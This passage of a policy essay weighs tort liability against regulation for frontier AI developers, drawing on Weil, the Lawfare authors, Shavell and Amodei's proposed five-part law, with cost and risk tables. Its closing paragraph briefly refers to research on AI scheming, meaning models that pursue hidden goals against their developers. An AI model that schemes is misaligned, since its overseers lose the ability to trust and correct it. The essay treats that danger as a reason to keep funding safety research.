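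Liability lets a company choose its precautions, which is an advantage if the company understands the danger better than regulators do. AI developers know far more than regulators about how they trained their models and what their tests found. But they don't know the chance of a catastrophe, and they have commercial reasons to be optimistic.

Van der Merwe and colleagues point out a further problem similar to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize's value. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each estimates the risk with some error. Under liability, those who underestimate it most will be the most eager to release. A rule that applies to all five doesn't depend on their estimates.

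In a post for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil argues that liability can work despite widespread disagreement about how large the risks are. Lawmakers don't have to settle the disagreement first, and a developer that believes its model is safe should expect to pay very little. But liability deters a developer least when it wrongly believes its model is safe. Compulsory insurance would help if the insurer had a better estimate of the risk than the developer.

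**Ability to pay.** This criterion strongly favours regulation. Anthropic's cash and the proceeds of its share sale would cover about 4% of a $5 trillion catastrophe. Common Dreams' opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards, so only licensing, testing and the power to stop a company can prevent a catastrophe. That conclusion is too strong, because damages for near misses and fees before training would take money from the developer while it can still pay. But no country has yet imposed either on AI developers.

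Some harm may escape lawsuits. Victims of a catastrophe may be unable to prove which system harmed them, or may not survive to sue. Harm can also be too indirect for a court to hold every contributor liable. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that hurts someone. No court would make Meta pay, although its decision to publish the model contributed to the harm. Weil thinks this may justify direct regulation of open models, which anyone can download and modify.

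Liability costs less to enforce than regulation because courts examine only companies that have caused harm, while regulators also have to check companies that may never cause any. Shavell's *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* makes this case for negligence. The saving is large when the alternative is checking millions of drivers, but small when it is checking a handful of frontier developers. Inspecting 20 models a year at $10 million each would cost a regulator $200 million. In the illustrative model, the company that owes no damages leaves $50 billion of expected harm a year if an accident would cost outsiders $5 trillion. The inspections would cover their cost if they prevented 0.4% of that harm.

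Liability therefore may have an advantage in knowledge and has a small one in cost, while regulation has a large advantage on the other two criteria. This fits Shavell's conclusion that the law should constrain major health and environmental hazards directly.

Liability may still be useful for such hazards. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that neither liability nor regulation alone generally produces the right amount of care, because regulators don't know enough about each company's risk and companies can escape lawsuits or run out of money. He concludes that using both together is generally better.

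To see why, suppose that in the illustrative model two developers each have $50 billion of business at stake, but one has a starting risk of 0.5% and the other 4%. A regulator can't tell which is which and requires both to spend $0.8 billion on safety.

| Policy | Safer developer | Riskier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Required spending only | $0.8 billion, 0.1% risk left | $0.8 billion, 0.8% risk left |
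| Strict liability for $200 billion only | $0.46 billion, 0.2% risk left | $1.5 billion, 0.2% risk left |
| Both | $0.8 billion, 0.1% risk left | $1.5 billion, 0.2% risk left |

*How a requirement and liability combine in the illustrative model.*

The requirement raises spending by the developer that would otherwise spend the least on safety. Liability leads the riskier developer to spend more than the requirement, and the regulator doesn't need to know which developer that is.

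### Which should come first

Writing in Lawfare, van der Merwe and his colleagues accept, as Weil does, that AI governance needs both liability for harm and restrictions on AI. They disagree with Weil about which it should mainly rely on.

The Lawfare article says regulation would probably be the choice if only one approach were possible. It proposes using tort law to fill the gap until regulation arrives and to support it afterwards. The article argues that tort law can adapt to new technology case by case and is harder for industry to capture, since a company would have to influence many courts in many states instead of one agency. But it also argues that tort law is inadequate for the largest harms and too slow to develop on its own.

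Weil wants to rely mainly on liability because he thinks the main problem is that developers don't bear the risks they create. He expects officials to make some rules too strict and others too lax, because they understand the technology less than developers do. He says a developer that expects to be liable would probably take any precaution that is clearly worth its cost, even without a rule requiring it. Officials also have no good way to make a company look for safety methods that nobody has invented yet.

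Weil proposes legislation because courts are slow, so his plan depends on new laws as much as regulation does. Without new laws, developers' incentives would remain roughly as weak as they are today.

Weil and the Lawfare article also disagree about innovation. Suppose a new system would earn its developer $3 billion, bring other people $10 billion in benefits and do $5 billion of expected harm. Society would gain $8 billion from its release. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose $2 billion and would keep it off the market. The Lawfare article treats this as a danger of strict liability. Weil would keep the liability and pay for the benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes. This would work if the government could identify the useful systems, though officials would have to be confident of a product's value to award it a prize of over $2 billion.

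Weil lists several gaps in his approach besides the possibility that near misses are rare. A developer might move abroad, where victims might be unable to collect damages unless countries such as the United States and China agreed to enforce each other's judgments. Liability would also be much less effective if a government took over AI development. Even a developer that would owe very large damages for a stolen model may be unable to keep out another country's hackers, so Weil would accept security rules along with direct government help.

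Weil's best argument for putting liability first, which he makes against the nuclear model, is that no regulator can write rules that would make a highly capable system safe. This is a strong objection to a detailed list of required precautions, but a weaker one to a power to block, because a regulator can recognise that a model is dangerous, or that its developer has no convincing evidence of safety, without knowing how to fix it. Liability works better than a power to block when the solution is unknown and someone has to pay people to look for it, but not when a single mistake could cause more harm than anyone could pay for.

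### Amodei's proposals

Amodei outlines a five-part law in the 30 November 2026 essay that announced Anthropic's training delay. Mathur reports the details, as does Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

| Part | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Make developers assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train a new frontier model or use it internally |
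| Testing and audits | Have government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and let regulators block releases, training or internal use |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's |
| Waiting period | Keep a much more capable model out of research on its successors for 60 to 90 days |
| Pacing | Block models above set levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match |

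*Amodei's five principles for frontier AI legislation.*

None of these is a general restriction on AI. The law would apply only to frontier companies, and according to Diario TI, Amodei prefers limits based on a model's capabilities to caps on computing power. He doesn't propose specific limits, though they would largely determine how strict the law was.

Two of the parts could make safety research more profitable. The waiting period would exempt safety work, so researchers could use the new AI model for safety while capability teams waited. In the illustrative model, this lowers λ, the real price of safety research. The pacing rule, like the conditional block described above, would make safety progress a condition of selling a more capable model.

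In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that regulation should not replace or weaken existing tort liability, and that complying with regulation should not protect a company from lawsuits. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) also reports that companies would stay liable even if they met the proposed requirements. Amodei also rejects the idea that liability alone is enough.

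However, Amodei describes a form of negligence liability, which would cover harm from a failure to take reasonable care and be divided according to fault. He doesn't ask for strict liability or for a charge on catastrophes whose damages no company could pay. His plan relies on testing and blocking to prevent those catastrophes, so it is much closer to the Lawfare article's position than to Weil's.

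Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about liability but doubts that the other requirements would be strong enough. A company could write a risk assessment that satisfied the law but revealed little. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's SB 53 and another of its own. Representative Greg Casar wants to go further than Amodei and permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

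A draft bill that Anthropic had earlier shared with congressional offices was narrower than Amodei's essay. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the government could block a model only if it risked $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or injuries. The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal judge, and no other federal agency could stop a release. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team said the draft preserved the role of state common law on liability but left out some newer ideas, including those in Amodei's first essay on pacing.

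Some members of Congress also want to strengthen liability. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses it. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft bill that would make it easier for victims to sue developers.

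### Whether obeying the rules should prevent a lawsuit

Under current American law, obeying safety rules helps a developer show that it was careful but doesn't normally protect it from negligence claims. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, make an economic case for giving companies more protection. They argue that because courts make mistakes, a careful company that can't predict whether it will lose a lawsuit may abandon a product that would have benefited everyone. A regulator can reduce this uncertainty by setting a standard in advance. They conclude that complying with the standard should sometimes rule out tort liability and sometimes only reduce the penalty.

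In the example of the two developers, if spending the required $0.8 billion protected a developer from all damages, the riskier one would cut its safety spending from $1.5 billion to $0.8 billion, and its risk would rise from 0.2% to 0.8%. If compliance only halved the damages to $100 billion, it would spend $1.24 billion and its risk would be 0.33%. Partial protection therefore keeps most of the incentive to spend on safety while making a mistaken judgment less ruinous.

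How much protection from liability a developer should get also depends on what the rule covers. If a regulator specifies a test for biological weapons and the developer runs it honestly, there is a reasonable case for stopping victims from arguing later that the developer should have run a slightly different test. Protection makes much less sense for a danger the rule doesn't mention, especially one the developer's own researchers had already noticed. Most research on scheming is about such dangers, and a developer with full protection would have little financial reason to fund that research.
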